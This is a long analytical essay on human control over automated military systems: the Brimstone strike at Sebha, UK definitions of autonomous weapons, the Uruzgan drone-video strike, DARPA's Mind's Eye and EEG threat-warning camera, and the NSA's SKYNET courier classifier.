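Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. The ministry thought the attack had most likely destroyed or badly damaged others, because the warhead is small and precise, and it was still assessing the damage when it published its statement. CSIS lists seven or eight vehicles destroyed and no reported harm to civilians. There were about a third as many fires as missiles. The other missiles may have hit vehicles that didn't burn, struck vehicles already hit, or found no target and destroyed themselves. MBDA's success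 rate of more than 98% in Afghanistan and Libya doesn't help explain what happened to them, because FlightGlobal reported it for the dual-mode missile, whose crews normally picked out each target with a laser.

Sebha was about as favourable a place to use the radar mode as the RAF was likely to find. NATO had watched the area, the vehicles stood together, and it made little legal difference which tank each missile selected. But the radar could not have distinguished a government tank from one that rebels had captured, or determined whether the risk to any civilians nearby was acceptable. People had to make both judgments beforehand, and the accuracy of those judgments depended on NATO's surveillance. The ministry did not state when anyone had last observed the site.

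It is harder to say whether people selected the targets, because the answer depends on what counts as a target. If the target was the tank park, commanders selected it and a human was in the loop. If each tank was a separate target, the missiles made the final selection after a person could no longer intervene. The 2012 US directive allows for a person to select a group of targets, which would favour the first reading. British ministers never discussed Sebha in these terms in the 2013 debates, but their promises about human control also depend on whether the target is the group or each vehicle in it.

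### What the doctrine note meant by "autonomous"

The Ministry of Defence published *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* as Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 in March 2011, as the campaign in Libya was starting. The ministry's doctrine centre wrote it to prompt debate inside the armed forces, and according to its preface it "does not describe a position of consensus". The note covers unmanned aircraft up to 2030. It does not cover Brimstone, because the ministry's guiding rule was that a system built mainly to deliver a warhead, and not to come back, is not an unmanned aircraft. Under that rule, the note would apply to a drone that searched an area of desert for tanks but not to a missile that did the same.

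The note distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system takes in data from its sensors and is "programmed to logically follow a pre-defined set of rules", so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It can choose between several courses of action without depending on human oversight, though people may still oversee it. Its individual actions may be unpredictable even if its overall activity is predictable.

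The ministry then narrowed its definition further, writing that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need the same understanding of a situation as a human. It said the armed forces should call a machine automated if it only followed rules, even if the rules were very complex and the machine looked autonomous. By this standard, Brimstone and a Phalanx gun that fires by itself are both plainly automated.

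The ministry did not use its own terms consistently. Its chapter on law and ethics listed C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx, among "autonomous weapon systems". Citing data from Brimstone, the ministry thought "a degree of autonomous operation" was probably already achievable where targets were easy to distinguish and little else was around. It gave a particular vehicle in a queue of traffic as an example of an object that is difficult to recognise, and a tank in uncluttered surroundings as a simple one, which was close to the situation at Sebha.

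Machine learning fits neither definition well. A program that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures does not understand its commander's intent, so it cannot be autonomous in the note's sense. But nobody wrote its rules in advance, and its builders may not be able to predict how it will classify an unfamiliar image. The ministry would probably have called it automated because it still follows instructions, but the term would then no longer have implied predictable behaviour.

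### "Only a small technical step"

The best-known passage describes a drone that patrols an area, looks for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. An attack that the supervisor then authorises has the same legal status as one by a crewed aircraft. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from this to letting the drone fire based on its own sensors, without asking a person. It said this "would be entirely legal" if someone could show that the controlling system properly assessed military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and satisfied the rules of engagement.

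The ministry heavily qualified this in the next paragraph. It said such operations would be a considerable technical challenge, and that testing and certifying the software would be slow and extremely expensive. It thought some form of artificial intelligence would be needed to apply the principles of distinction and proportionality, which involve ambiguity and call for judgement. It reported a consensus that this would arrive in 5 to 15 years, roughly 2016 to 2026, though some estimates were far later. Until then, it expected people to keep intervening at key stages of missions that involved weapons, except for "some niche tasks". It had no intention at the time of developing systems without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons, though it did want more automation where this made systems more effective.

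The two paragraphs are compatible if the small step is only connecting the recognition software to the trigger. Making that connection is easy even though it is hard to know whether the software is good enough to justify it. A force under pressure might be tempted to connect the software before finding out.

The ministry justified systems already in service on grounds of necessity. Phalanx and C-RAM passed their legal reviews partly because a person could not respond to incoming fire in time, and because the damage expected without C-RAM's automatic mode would justify the collateral damage expected from using it. An attack by a drone searching for tanks would rarely be so urgent.

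The ministry also considered responsibility for mistakes. Legal responsibility lies with the last person to authorise the activity, but this assumes that the machine will behave predictably afterwards. That assumption becomes weaker as missions get longer and the surroundings more complicated. A Brimstone flies faster than sound for up to about 20 kilometres, so its search lasts about a minute, and a crew can reasonably take responsibility for what it does in that time. For a drone that flies over a city for a day, the ministry wanted a person supervising throughout, a two-way data link and probably a log of authorisations and decisions. It said the link "may not need to be continuous", which leaves open what the drone could do while disconnected.

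The 2011 doctrine note expressed more unease about ethics than ministers later did in Parliament. The ministry worried that wars without risk to one's own side might become too easy to start, and it suggested that the United States would not have carried out strikes on the same scale in Pakistan and Yemen without drones. The note also gave the opposing argument that a robot can't hate, and that no robot would have carried out the My Lai massacre out of anger. It urged Britain to decide quickly what machine behaviour would be acceptable, because time might be running out.

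### What ministers promised in 2013

Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, gave the best-known British assurance in the House of Lords on 26 March 2013. Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013), the official record, records his promise that the operation of weapons "will always—always—be under human control". He also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, that none existed anywhere, and that none were likely for many years, if at all.

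Astor was answering Lord West, who saw considerable merit in autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes and asked whether Britain was giving them up. Astor replied with the doctrine note's distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. An automatic system reacts to a few stimuli in the same way each time, as a car's gearbox does. A fully autonomous one would use artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions based on a complex environment, and nobody could fully predict the results. Britain had some naval defences that could run in automatic mode, and naval personnel always set their parameters.

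The Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt had to be more exact on 17 June, in a short Commons debate secured by the Labour MP Nia Griffith. Hansard (2013) records Griffith describing the weapons that worried her as ones that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further human involvement. Her definition was close to the one in the 2012 US directive and set a much lower bar for autonomy than the British note does. Burt accepted it, then repeated that Britain had no such weapons and no intention of developing them, and that nobody had built one yet.

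Paul Flynn, another Labour MP, asked how this differed from an existing naval weapon that worked entirely by itself once somebody had set its parameters. Burt answered that setting the parameters "is the human element", and that nobody would need to press a button for each shot if missiles were coming at a ship. He did not explain why such a weapon did not "select and engage" targets after activation, and on a plain reading it does both. His answer works only if "select" means more than matching an object to criteria people have set, which brings back much of the demanding definition Burt had just passed over.

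The Brimstone salvo at Sebha would also meet Burt's test for human control, because people set the search area, the stopping point and the kind of vehicle to target. *Killer Robots*, a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, set a much stricter standard by calling for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

The ministry's 2011 definition of autonomy makes its pledge not to develop autonomous weapons easier to keep. If the ministry bought a drone that patrolled a desert for a day and fired at whatever its software recognised as a tank, the 2011 note would class it as automated, because it would follow rules without understanding anything. The pledge would not cover it, and ministers could say it was under human control because somebody had set its parameters that morning. The ministry also predicted in the note that automated systems would come to do broadly what self-aware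 ones could do, while being easier to certify. If that was right, the armed forces could get most of the military benefit without owning any weapon that the ministry defined as autonomous.

Ministers also made a promise that would have been harder to evade, that "no planned offensive systems" would be able to attack targets without involving a human in the decision. This probably rules out the desert drone, at least on a strict reading of "involving", but it covers only systems planned at the time.

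Astor's written answer of November 2014, the Ministry of Defence's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014), came closest to a claim that outsiders could check. He stated that in British operations a person assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. He added that people also found the targets in all but a very small number of cases, which involved defensive systems such as Phalanx. At Sebha three years earlier, people had assessed the vehicles as a group and authorised the release, but each missile had found its own target, and the attack was not defensive. Astor's answer also appears to conflict with the doctrine note over Phalanx. He said that a person had to authorise its fire, whereas the note argued that there was no time for a human response. Both can be true if switching on the automatic mode counts as the authorisation.

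### The government's reasons

The ministry had a fair case for limiting what counted as autonomous. Its doctrine criticised companies for calling their products autonomous when the military would not, and in the March debate Lord Harris quoted BAE Systems' description of its Mantis drone as "able to think for itself". If every machine with a sensor and a trigger is autonomous, the word also covers weapons that few people want to ban. The ministry reserved it for machines that would raise new moral and legal questions. But some of those questions, such as who is answerable when a missile hits the wrong truck, also arise with less advanced weapons.

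Burt gave separate reasons for refusing a national moratorium, which a UN expert, Christof Heyns, had recommended that spring. He thought the Geneva Conventions and their protocols were sufficient, because Britain has to review every new weapon and may not field one that cannot comply. When Griffith said that robots might never meet the requirements of the law, Burt went further and said that they would not. The doctrine note had left this question open, and had found nothing unlawful about a machine that met the requirements. If Burt was right, Britain would have lost nothing by accepting a moratorium. But his real objection seems to have been that Britain had to reserve the right to use the technology. He said that nobody could know how it would develop and that it would be wrong to deny troops "legitimate and effective capabilities".

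### How the definition changed

In 2017 the ministry replaced the note with new doctrine that kept the test of understanding "higher-level intent". According to Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, the ministry now acknowledged that other states defined autonomous weapons differently. It also confirmed that Britain would not develop autonomous weapons as Britain defined them.

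A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence then asked the government to align the definition with the one "used by the rest of the world". Ministers refused in April 2018. A few weeks later the ministry loosened its position slightly in a concept note called *Human-Machine Teaming*. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the campaign group Article 36, describes an annex that kept the official definition but linked it to ethical and legal debates, where autonomy implies agency. For other purposes, the annex suggested treating autonomy as a matter of degree and weighing it against direct human control for a given task. Article 36 called this a subtle but significant change, because it thought the old definition had let ministers sound progressive without accepting any constraint.

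In 2023, after ten months of work, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems concluded that the government must ensure human control "at all stages of a system's lifecycle, from design to deployment". Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) also quotes the committee's conclusion that the ministry's aim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" with AI had not "lived up to reality". Control at the design stage would include decisions such as which vehicles Brimstone's software accepts, which nobody in a cockpit can change.

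By 2025 the language used in the Commons was very different from Astor's. Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* records that on 30 June 2025 the MP Markus Campbell-Savours told the defence minister Luke Pollard that the government's strategic defence review had rightly stressed the importance of autonomous weapons systems to Britain's defence. Under the 2011 definition, such systems would have needed a human level of understanding. Campbell-Savours also quoted the review's warning that Britain's competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards. Pollard answered that Britain would keep to its legal obligations and the values of its society, and was taking part in international talks on lethal autonomy. Like Burt, he relied on international humanitarian law.

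According to Think Defence, the Ministry of Defence said on 19 October 2026 that operational clearances were in place to support the use of Brimstone 3, a later version of the missile, on the RAF's Protector drone. Crews fly Protector remotely, so a person can still choose each target before launch.

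## Spotting threats on video: the Uruzgan strike and DARPA's threat-warning camera

The RAF's attack at Sebha relied on surveillance that people had done beforehand. By 2010 US forces in Afghanistan were collecting far more video than people could watch. In November of that year General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he needed 19 analysts to process the video from one Predator drone. According to The Washington Times (2010), he expected to need 2,000 for a Predator with the next generation of sensors, some of which could combine thousands of video feeds to cover an area the size of a city. Cartwright said an analyst "stares at Death TV for hours on end" looking for a target, and called this a waste of manpower.

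Buying more drones made the problem worse, because each one could carry more cameras. Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) published projections from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that the number of separate camera views would grow faster than the number of drone patrols.

Lieutenant General John Koziol, who ran the Pentagon's surveillance task force, wanted software to filter the video for his analysts. A manager at the contractor Harris Corporation thought this would be possible within three years. Three years later, RAND's *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013) made the fairly modest recommendation of software that directs analysts to the significant frames and focuses on particular targets and surroundings. It suggested starting with tools such as background subtraction, which removes the parts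 of a picture that have not changed.

In February 2010, US helicopters killed at least 15 civilians in Uruzgan province after more people than usual had watched the group on video for nearly four hours. The strike casts doubt on the assumption behind all of the above, that the main difficulty was a shortage of people to watch.

### The people watching the convoy

At about 3 a.m. on 21 February, a dozen US special operations soldiers and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio calls for fighters to gather and attack them. A few miles to the north, an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles driving towards the village. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) uses the US Army and Air Force investigations to reconstruct what happened next.

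Two SUVs and a pickup were carrying more than two dozen people. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, lists shopkeepers going to buy supplies, students, people seeking medical treatment and families visiting relatives. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and they had met before dawn to cross Taliban territory together. The Americans took the early hour and the vehicles travelling together as signs of an attack.

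The Army captain commanding the operation on the ground could not see the vehicles. The gunship's cameras were not sharp enough to show whether the passengers had weapons, and the gunship soon ran low on fuel and left. The captain then depended on a Predator drone, whose pilot, camera operator and intelligence coordinator sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

Video analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched the same pictures. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book by Andrew Cockburn, one analyst watched the screen while another typed up conclusions for a "screener", who sent them to Nevada by text chat. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the lead screener was a civilian employee of the contractor SAIC. The coordinator in Nevada read the messages aloud, the pilot radioed them to an air controller in Afghanistan, and the controller told the captain. The screeners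 could not speak to the controller and did not hear what the pilot told him.

People made every identification from the drone's pictures. The operation would usually be described as having a human in the loop throughout, because any attack needed the captain's approval and a helicopter pilot to carry it out.

### How the reports changed

The controller had decided to seek a strike before the Predator arrived. At 4:55 he told the gunship, "We're gonna have to work on trying to get enough to engage". The rules of engagement required evidence of an imminent threat and "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. But the controller and the drone crew mostly used the term to mean seeing a weapon, a usage the Army investigation later criticised.

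At 5:34 the screeners reported a possible weapon on one man, and the pilot passed this on as a "possible rifle". According to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, the special operations headquarters in Kandahar logged a much stronger report from the captain two minutes later. He reported that surveillance had positively identified 43 to 55 people "in two groups carrying weapons". By 6:30 the helicopter crews believed they were flying to fight 35 to 50 Taliban in trucks with heavy weapons. The captain had asked for helicopters as a precaution, but the crews thought his soldiers were already fighting.

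When the drone crew could not find weapons, they assumed the men were hiding them. After the camera operator noticed cold spots on the passengers' chests, the pilot said, "They wrap their [shit] up in their man dresses". The screeners were sometimes wrong too. When the passengers got out to pray at about 6:17, both the screeners and the crew reported weapons, but there were none.

The screeners did better at identifying children. Between 5:36 and 5:38 they reported at least one child, then two. The camera operator swore and said he doubted anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot told the controller there were "two possible children", and later told investigators that he said "possible" when the crew were unsure of a screener's report. An intelligence sergeant at another headquarters maintained that the screeners themselves had said "possible" every time before the strike, but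 the messages he read to investigators did not include the word.

At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 "military-aged males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether he meant "teenagers or toddlers". The camera operator guessed that they were about 12 without asking the screeners, and the pilot changed this to "early teens". The screeners then agreed that they were adolescents and reduced the number to one. The controller replied that "12-13 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous". Holder points out that only the words for the people in the picture had changed in those two minutes. The vehicles were carrying as many as four children under six.

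By then the convoy had also turned west, away from Khod. The captain thought two fighter jets flying over had scared the drivers, and he and the drone crew suspected the vehicles were circling round to attack from the side. The lead screener had followed the convoy on a map and disagreed. She wrote that the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" (blue forces are the Americans and their allies). The coordinator in Nevada dismissed her message, and nobody passed it to the controller.

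### The decision and the deaths

The captain had the authority to order the strike himself. At 7:40 the controller announced that the captain had made a positive identification from the reported weapons, the apparent ages and sexes of the passengers, and the intercepted calls. More calls about fighters joining up were then intercepted. The captain also heard that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an attack. He came to believe that the convoy would finish surrounding his soldiers.

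Staff in Kandahar were reaching a different conclusion from the same video. The officer on duty overnight had been in the post for three weeks and mostly just watched. But soon after 8:00 a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, advised that he could see no hostile act or intent, and that the likely presence of children worried him. His commander was under pressure from a superior to strike but agreed instead to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them. (Cowan later confused matters by testifying that the convoy had met the definition of an imminent threat all along.)

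The captain did not know about this plan. He said he had told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to authorise an attack. An officer there said the staff would have stopped him if they had known. The investigators could not determine whether he had told Kandahar, because the record of his reports available to them ended at 6:50.

At 8:46 two Kiowa helicopters, whose crews could not see the drone's video, attacked the convoy with missiles and rockets. The convoy was then 7 to 13 miles from the captain, depending on the account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the Predator did not fire, and the Kiowa crew stopped shooting when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead and 12 wounded. Elders from the victims' villages counted 23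 dead, including two boys, three-year-old Daoud and four-year-old Murtaza. The Americans paid each bereaved family about $4,800.

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) blamed inaccurate reports from the drone crew and poor analysis at the command posts. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two. Nobody faced a court martial, and the Army found no breach of the law or the rules of engagement.

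Holder thinks the main fault, which this explanation misses, was that the people involved concentrated on meeting the requirements for a lawful strike and never seriously asked whether the passengers might be civilians. More accurate reporting would probably have prevented the attack if the Army was right, but if Holder is right, those involved might have justified a strike despite accurate reports. The exchange about the children supports Holder, because the controller heard about them and responded by treating them as possible fighters. But Cowan was also concerned with the rules, and they led him to advise against a strike, though he was not in Khod expecting to be surrounded. Holder acknowledges that a single case cannot show how common this behaviour was.

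The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question their computer's output. The people watching the convoy had hours, but the drone crew spent much of that time finding new reasons for what they already believed. Software that counted children more accurately might have made reports of children harder to dismiss, but it could not have made the pilot relay the screener's doubts about the flanking manoeuvre.

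### Mind's Eye: teaching software verbs

A month after the strike, DARPA invited proposals for a programme called Mind's Eye. Machine vision could already recognise a range of objects, and DARPA wanted it to recognise actions as well. *Artificial intelligence and machine vision for unmanned vehicle smart cameras* (Keller, 2010) described the intended product as a smart camera for ground robots small enough for a soldier to carry. UPI noted that a robot with an ordinary camera could take over a scout's dangerous job, but somebody would still have to interpret its video. According to Vision Systems Design's *Smarter software helps military surveillance*, DARPA hoped a camera that reported only activities of interest would let one soldier monitor several observation posts.

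The programme began in September 2010. Communications of the ACM reported 12 research teams, plus three more that would fit the software to unmanned vehicles. The software had to detect actions described by 48 English verbs in video and write short descriptions of what was happening. According to Lawlor, it was also supposed to determine whether the actions were suspicious.

In 2011 Airforce Technology reported preliminary results in which software recognised activities in varied videos and described them in text. Colorado State University's *Mind's Eye*, by a research team whose part in the programme ended in spring 2013, gives the example of a video in which two men meet. The software correctly detected that one man picked up a briefcase and that the other stopped walking. It also reported that the second man had arrived, which the researchers called debatable because he might only have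 stopped to meet the first.

This was progress in describing movement, but a verb can also imply a judgement about intent. At 5:40 on the morning of the Uruzgan strike, the screeners wrote that a man had "assisted" a child into an SUV. At about the same time, the drone crew thought they saw men throw somebody into the pickup, and the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields". It is unclear whether they were describing the same event. A program would have had to decide from the same blurred figures whether someone was being helped or forced, and its decision would have greatly affected whether the men looked like Taliban.

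### How the threat-warning camera worked

The Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS) had a narrower task and kept a person in the machine's search. DARPA's *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* reports that it was for troops without advanced radar or drone coverage, who were missing 47% or more of targets with binoculars, cameras and portable radars. DARPA started the programme in 2008. HRL Laboratories, owned by Boeing and General Motors, developed the system with the University of California, San Diego, and two smaller companies, according to Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* (2012).

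A 120-megapixel video camera on a tripod covered 120 degrees of the horizon. Algorithms on a laptop or a larger computer searched the video for possible threats, but they also flagged many harmless events, such as a passing bird or a swaying branch.

The computer showed the selected images, about ten a second, to a person wearing an EEG cap, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. When someone sees a rare thing they are looking for, the brain usually produces a signal called the P300, a small rise in voltage that typically comes about 300 milliseconds later. By then about three more images have appeared, so the computer has to match each response to an earlier image. DARPA said the method could work even if the person was not aware of having noticed anything. The system then highlighted the images that had produced a response.

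DARPA did not explain how its engineers built the image algorithms, so these may have used hand-written rules, machine learning or both. The program that interpreted the EEG almost certainly learned from data. The usual method is to show a person images whose contents are known and fit the program to that person's responses. Devi Parikh, a computer vision researcher, warned in MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) that P300 signals might differ enough between people to require training or personalised processing, which would make the system harder to use widely.

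### What the 2012 figures measured

DARPA reported that the camera and algorithms alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the person with the cap cut this to five, out of 2,304 "target events" an hour, and the system recognised 91% of the targets. When the testers added a commercial radar, detection rose to 100%.

MIT Technology Review published percentages of about 35% for the algorithms alone and 0.2% with the person, which match the number of false alarms divided by 2,304. But "target events" seems to mean real targets, and a false alarm rate has to be calculated from the harmless events. DARPA did not say how many of those there were, so its figures are not enough to calculate the true rate. The hourly counts are easier to interpret. Using the person's brain responses cut false alarms by more than 99%, from one every four or five seconds to one every 12 minutes.

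If all 2,304 events were real targets, one appeared every 1.6 seconds, and the system missed about 200 an hour. Very few guard posts are that busy. At a post with one real threat a day, five false alarms an hour would mean about 120 false alarms for each real threat. That assumes the false-alarm rate would stay the same, which is uncertain because the tests did not show how well people keep responding after hours in which almost nothing happens.

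According to MIT Technology Review, the participant reviewed footage that the testers had shot at military sites in the desert and rain forest, so the 91% comes from recordings. DARPA described "field tests" in the Arizona desert, in tropical terrain in Hawaii and in open country in California, which might suggest that someone wearing the cap was watching for threats as they appeared. Recordings are a reasonable way to score a detector, since the testers can establish in advance where the targets are, but they are less useful for learning how a tired or frightened soldier would perform.

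The "targets" in this footage were incidents such as people on foot or approaching vehicles. The system did not determine whether they were hostile, so flagging the three vehicles on the road in Uruzgan would have counted as a success.

### A human judgement or one more sensor

The P300 response is arguably a judgement. It depends on what the person knows and has been told to look for, and it distinguished people from swaying branches far better than DARPA's algorithms did. Analysts watching ordinary video also notice things before they can explain them.

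But the analyst can then look again, ask a colleague or decide that the first impression was wrong. At this stage, the brain of the person in the cap worked much more like a sensor. The person had about a tenth of a second for each picture and gave no reasons. Parikh said that the system used human vision "without having the humans do any 'work'". The computer even determined whether a response had occurred, by comparing a noisy signal with a threshold its designers had chosen.

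Military Embedded Systems reported that the system highlighted images "for further review", so a person could then examine a flagged picture at normal speed and judge what to do about it. This would have been nearly impossible during the test, when about 2,100 events were flagged an hour, leaving less than two seconds for each, but there would be plenty of time at a quiet post.

That second look could not recover what the system had already discarded. The person never saw a threat that the algorithms missed. If the algorithms found a threat but the person's brain did not respond clearly enough, the computer could drop the image even though no one had decided it was harmless. DARPA did not say how many targets were missed in each way.

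MIT Technology Review called CT2WS a "human-in-the-loop" system, which was accurate in that a person helped the system detect possible threats. But CT2WS had no weapon, and a P300 response would be a poor substitute for approving an attack, because it can occur before a person knows what they have seen, let alone whether attacking it would be lawful.

DARPA gave Army officials a final demonstration at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and arranged to hand the technology to the Army's Night Vision Lab. HRL Laboratories' *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011) also reported the handover. Its date is probably a year too early, since the trade press covered the results in September 2012. Neither announcement mentioned an order for the troops, and Parikh thought the EEG technology was still in its infancy. DARPA had designed the parts so that the Army could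 use them separately. Soldiers who used the camera and algorithms without the cap would have had to sort through the 810 false alarms an hour themselves.

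## The NSA's search for couriers in Pakistani phone records

DARPA's camera could show a soldier a picture of whatever it had flagged. But in 2012 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, was looking for al-Qaeda couriers it might never have seen or overheard. Its researchers had records of how people used about 55 million phones in Pakistan, and they trained a program to pick out phones whose owners behaved like couriers. The NSA called the project SKYNET, also the name of the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

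The NSA looked for couriers because they could lead to the people they worked for. According to The Intercept (2015), the CIA had located Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier, partly through phone calling patterns. SKYNET had no weapon and could not order an attack. But it searched for people, whereas Patriot and Brimstone searched for missiles and tanks, and it used machine learning instead of a human-written description of a courier's phone use.

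### How the program scored a phone

NSA researchers described the experiment in *SKYNET*, a set of slides dated 5 June 2012 that Edward Snowden later leaked. They used metadata, which includes when a phone made a call and which cell tower it was using, but not what anyone said. They took every phone identifier they had seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. An identifier is a phone number or the identity of a SIM card, so one person may have several.

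The researchers calculated 80 features of each phone's travel and use. One was the number of different cell towers the phone had connected to, because the known couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. The researchers avoided call chaining, in which analysts start from a known suspect and follow his calls outwards, because they wanted to find strangers who used their phones in ways similar to the couriers.

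The NSA had only seven examples to work from, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity, taken from couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The pairs may have belonged to fewer than seven people, since one courier could have used several SIM cards, and the NSA itself listed frequent changes of SIM card as a suspicious habit. Press accounts usually describe the pairs as seven known terrorists.

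The first program averaged the couriers' features and measured how close every other phone was to that average. It performed poorly, flagging 20% of ordinary phones at the setting that caught half the couriers. Random guessing would have flagged 50%. Earlier trials had looked better, but performance fell sharply when the researchers compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region.

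They then tried a random forest, a common machine-learning method built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 20 towers last week and, if so, whether it made fewer than three calls. (These questions are invented; the slides do not list the real ones.) The computer chooses the questions and cut-offs that best separate the couriers in its examples from everyone else. A single tree tends to pick up coincidences, such as two of the couriers having travelled on a Tuesday. A forest therefore contains many trees, each built from a different random part of the data, and a phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. The best-performing version used only the features labelled "outgoing", presumably those of calls and messages the phone's user had started.

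### Seven couriers and 100,000 strangers

To test the forest, the researchers hid one of the seven pairs, trained the program on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, and checked how highly it scored the hidden pair. They repeated this for each pair. The hidden couriers had to stand out from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which the researchers assumed did not belong to couriers. The assumption was reasonable, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a sample of that size would contain only about two of them.

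The researchers wrote that they could find couriers with very few false alarms "if we're allowed to miss half of them". At that threshold, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones.

They then looked for more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier", taking the mobile numbers and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. Training on these as well lowered the false alarm rate to 0.008% at the same miss rate. The improvement may be real, since the test still used the original seven pairs, but the choice of new examples was partly circular, because the researchers selected phones by their travel patterns and then taught the program that couriers travel that way. A courier whom the reports correctly identified but who seldom travelled would have been left out.

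Both rates are also imprecise because they rest on small counts. A rate of 0.008% among 100,000 phones is eight phones. Half of seven couriers is three or four, and one courier scoring slightly higher or lower would move the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Another of the researchers' measures, the average of one divided by each hidden courier's rank, got slightly worse with the extra examples, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14. If the average covers all seven, no hidden courier ranked first in either test, because a single first place would have raised it to at least 1/7.

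### From 100,000 phones to 55 million

At a false alarm rate of 0.18%, the program would wrongly flag 99,000 of 55 million phones. At 0.008%, it would still wrongly flag 4,400.

The share of flagged phones that belong to couriers depends on how many couriers there are, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. If there were 100, each with one phone, the program would find 50 of them at a 50% miss rate. At the lower false alarm rate it would flag 4,450 phones in total, of which about 1% would be couriers'. At the higher rate, the share would be about one in 2,000. With 1,000 couriers, about 10% of the phones flagged at the lower rate would be couriers', and with 10 couriers, only about 0.1%. The rocket launchers hidden among a district's vehicles pose the same problem, but couriers would be far rarer.

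Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* both published the figure of 99,000. The multiplication is right, but the figure assumes that the NSA flagged every phone above that threshold, and the slides contain no sign that it did. When the researchers ran the forest on all 55 million identifiers, they ranked the results by score and examined the top 100 and top 500.

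Ranking limits the number of false alarms, since a list of 500 can't contain more than 500 of them. If 20 of the 100 imagined couriers were in the top 500, 4% of the list would be couriers, about four times the share at the 0.008% setting. Analysts would have 480 false leads to check instead of 4,400, but they would miss 80 couriers instead of 50.

The NSA did not know how many real couriers were in its top 500, but it knew that 21 of the 500 identifiers were already under surveillance. A random selection of 500 would be expected to include 0.64. The top 100 included 6, or 46 times as many as expected by chance. The researchers took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", and the results were clearly not due to chance.

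But being under surveillance is weak evidence that someone is a courier. The chance figure implies that the NSA was already monitoring about one in 800 of the phones in the comparison. The Intercept reported that the visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's spy agency, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The number of monitored identifiers in the top 500 rose from 5 to 21 after the researchers added the examples from intelligence reports. Phones that appear in such reports are especially likely to be under surveillance, and the researchers did not state whether they removed their training examples before counting. If they left them in, part of the rise came from phones the program had been trained on.

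The test on 100,000 phones was too small to measure how accurate the top of the list was. Only about one phone in 110,000 scored high enough to be among the top 500 of 55 million.

A list on which 4% of the names are right would be remarkably good for an analyst deciding whom to investigate, since picking phones at random would find one courier in every 550,000. If someone used the same list to choose whom to attack, 24 out of 25 attacks would hit the wrong person.

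### The journalist near the top of the list

One of the last slides has a photograph of Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The researchers wrote that the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore was "PROB" (probably) his. The slide gives his terrorism watch list number, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera.

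Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received tapes from him as part of his work as a journalist. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, who had interviewed bin Laden in 1997, called Zaidan a first-class journalist. The NSA declined to explain the label.

SKYNET probably did not produce that label. The Intercept pointed out that Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so the government must have had a file on him before the program scored his phone. The researchers seem to have presented him as a success because the score matched the file. If Zaidan is telling the truth, he was a false alarm and the file was wrong too.

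The program worked in a narrow sense. Zaidan moved between the same cities as couriers and probably used his phone in similar ways, because he was trying to reach some of the same people. But phone records do not show why someone travels. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, and tracing his contacts, which the experiment deliberately left out, would probably have made him look more suspicious.

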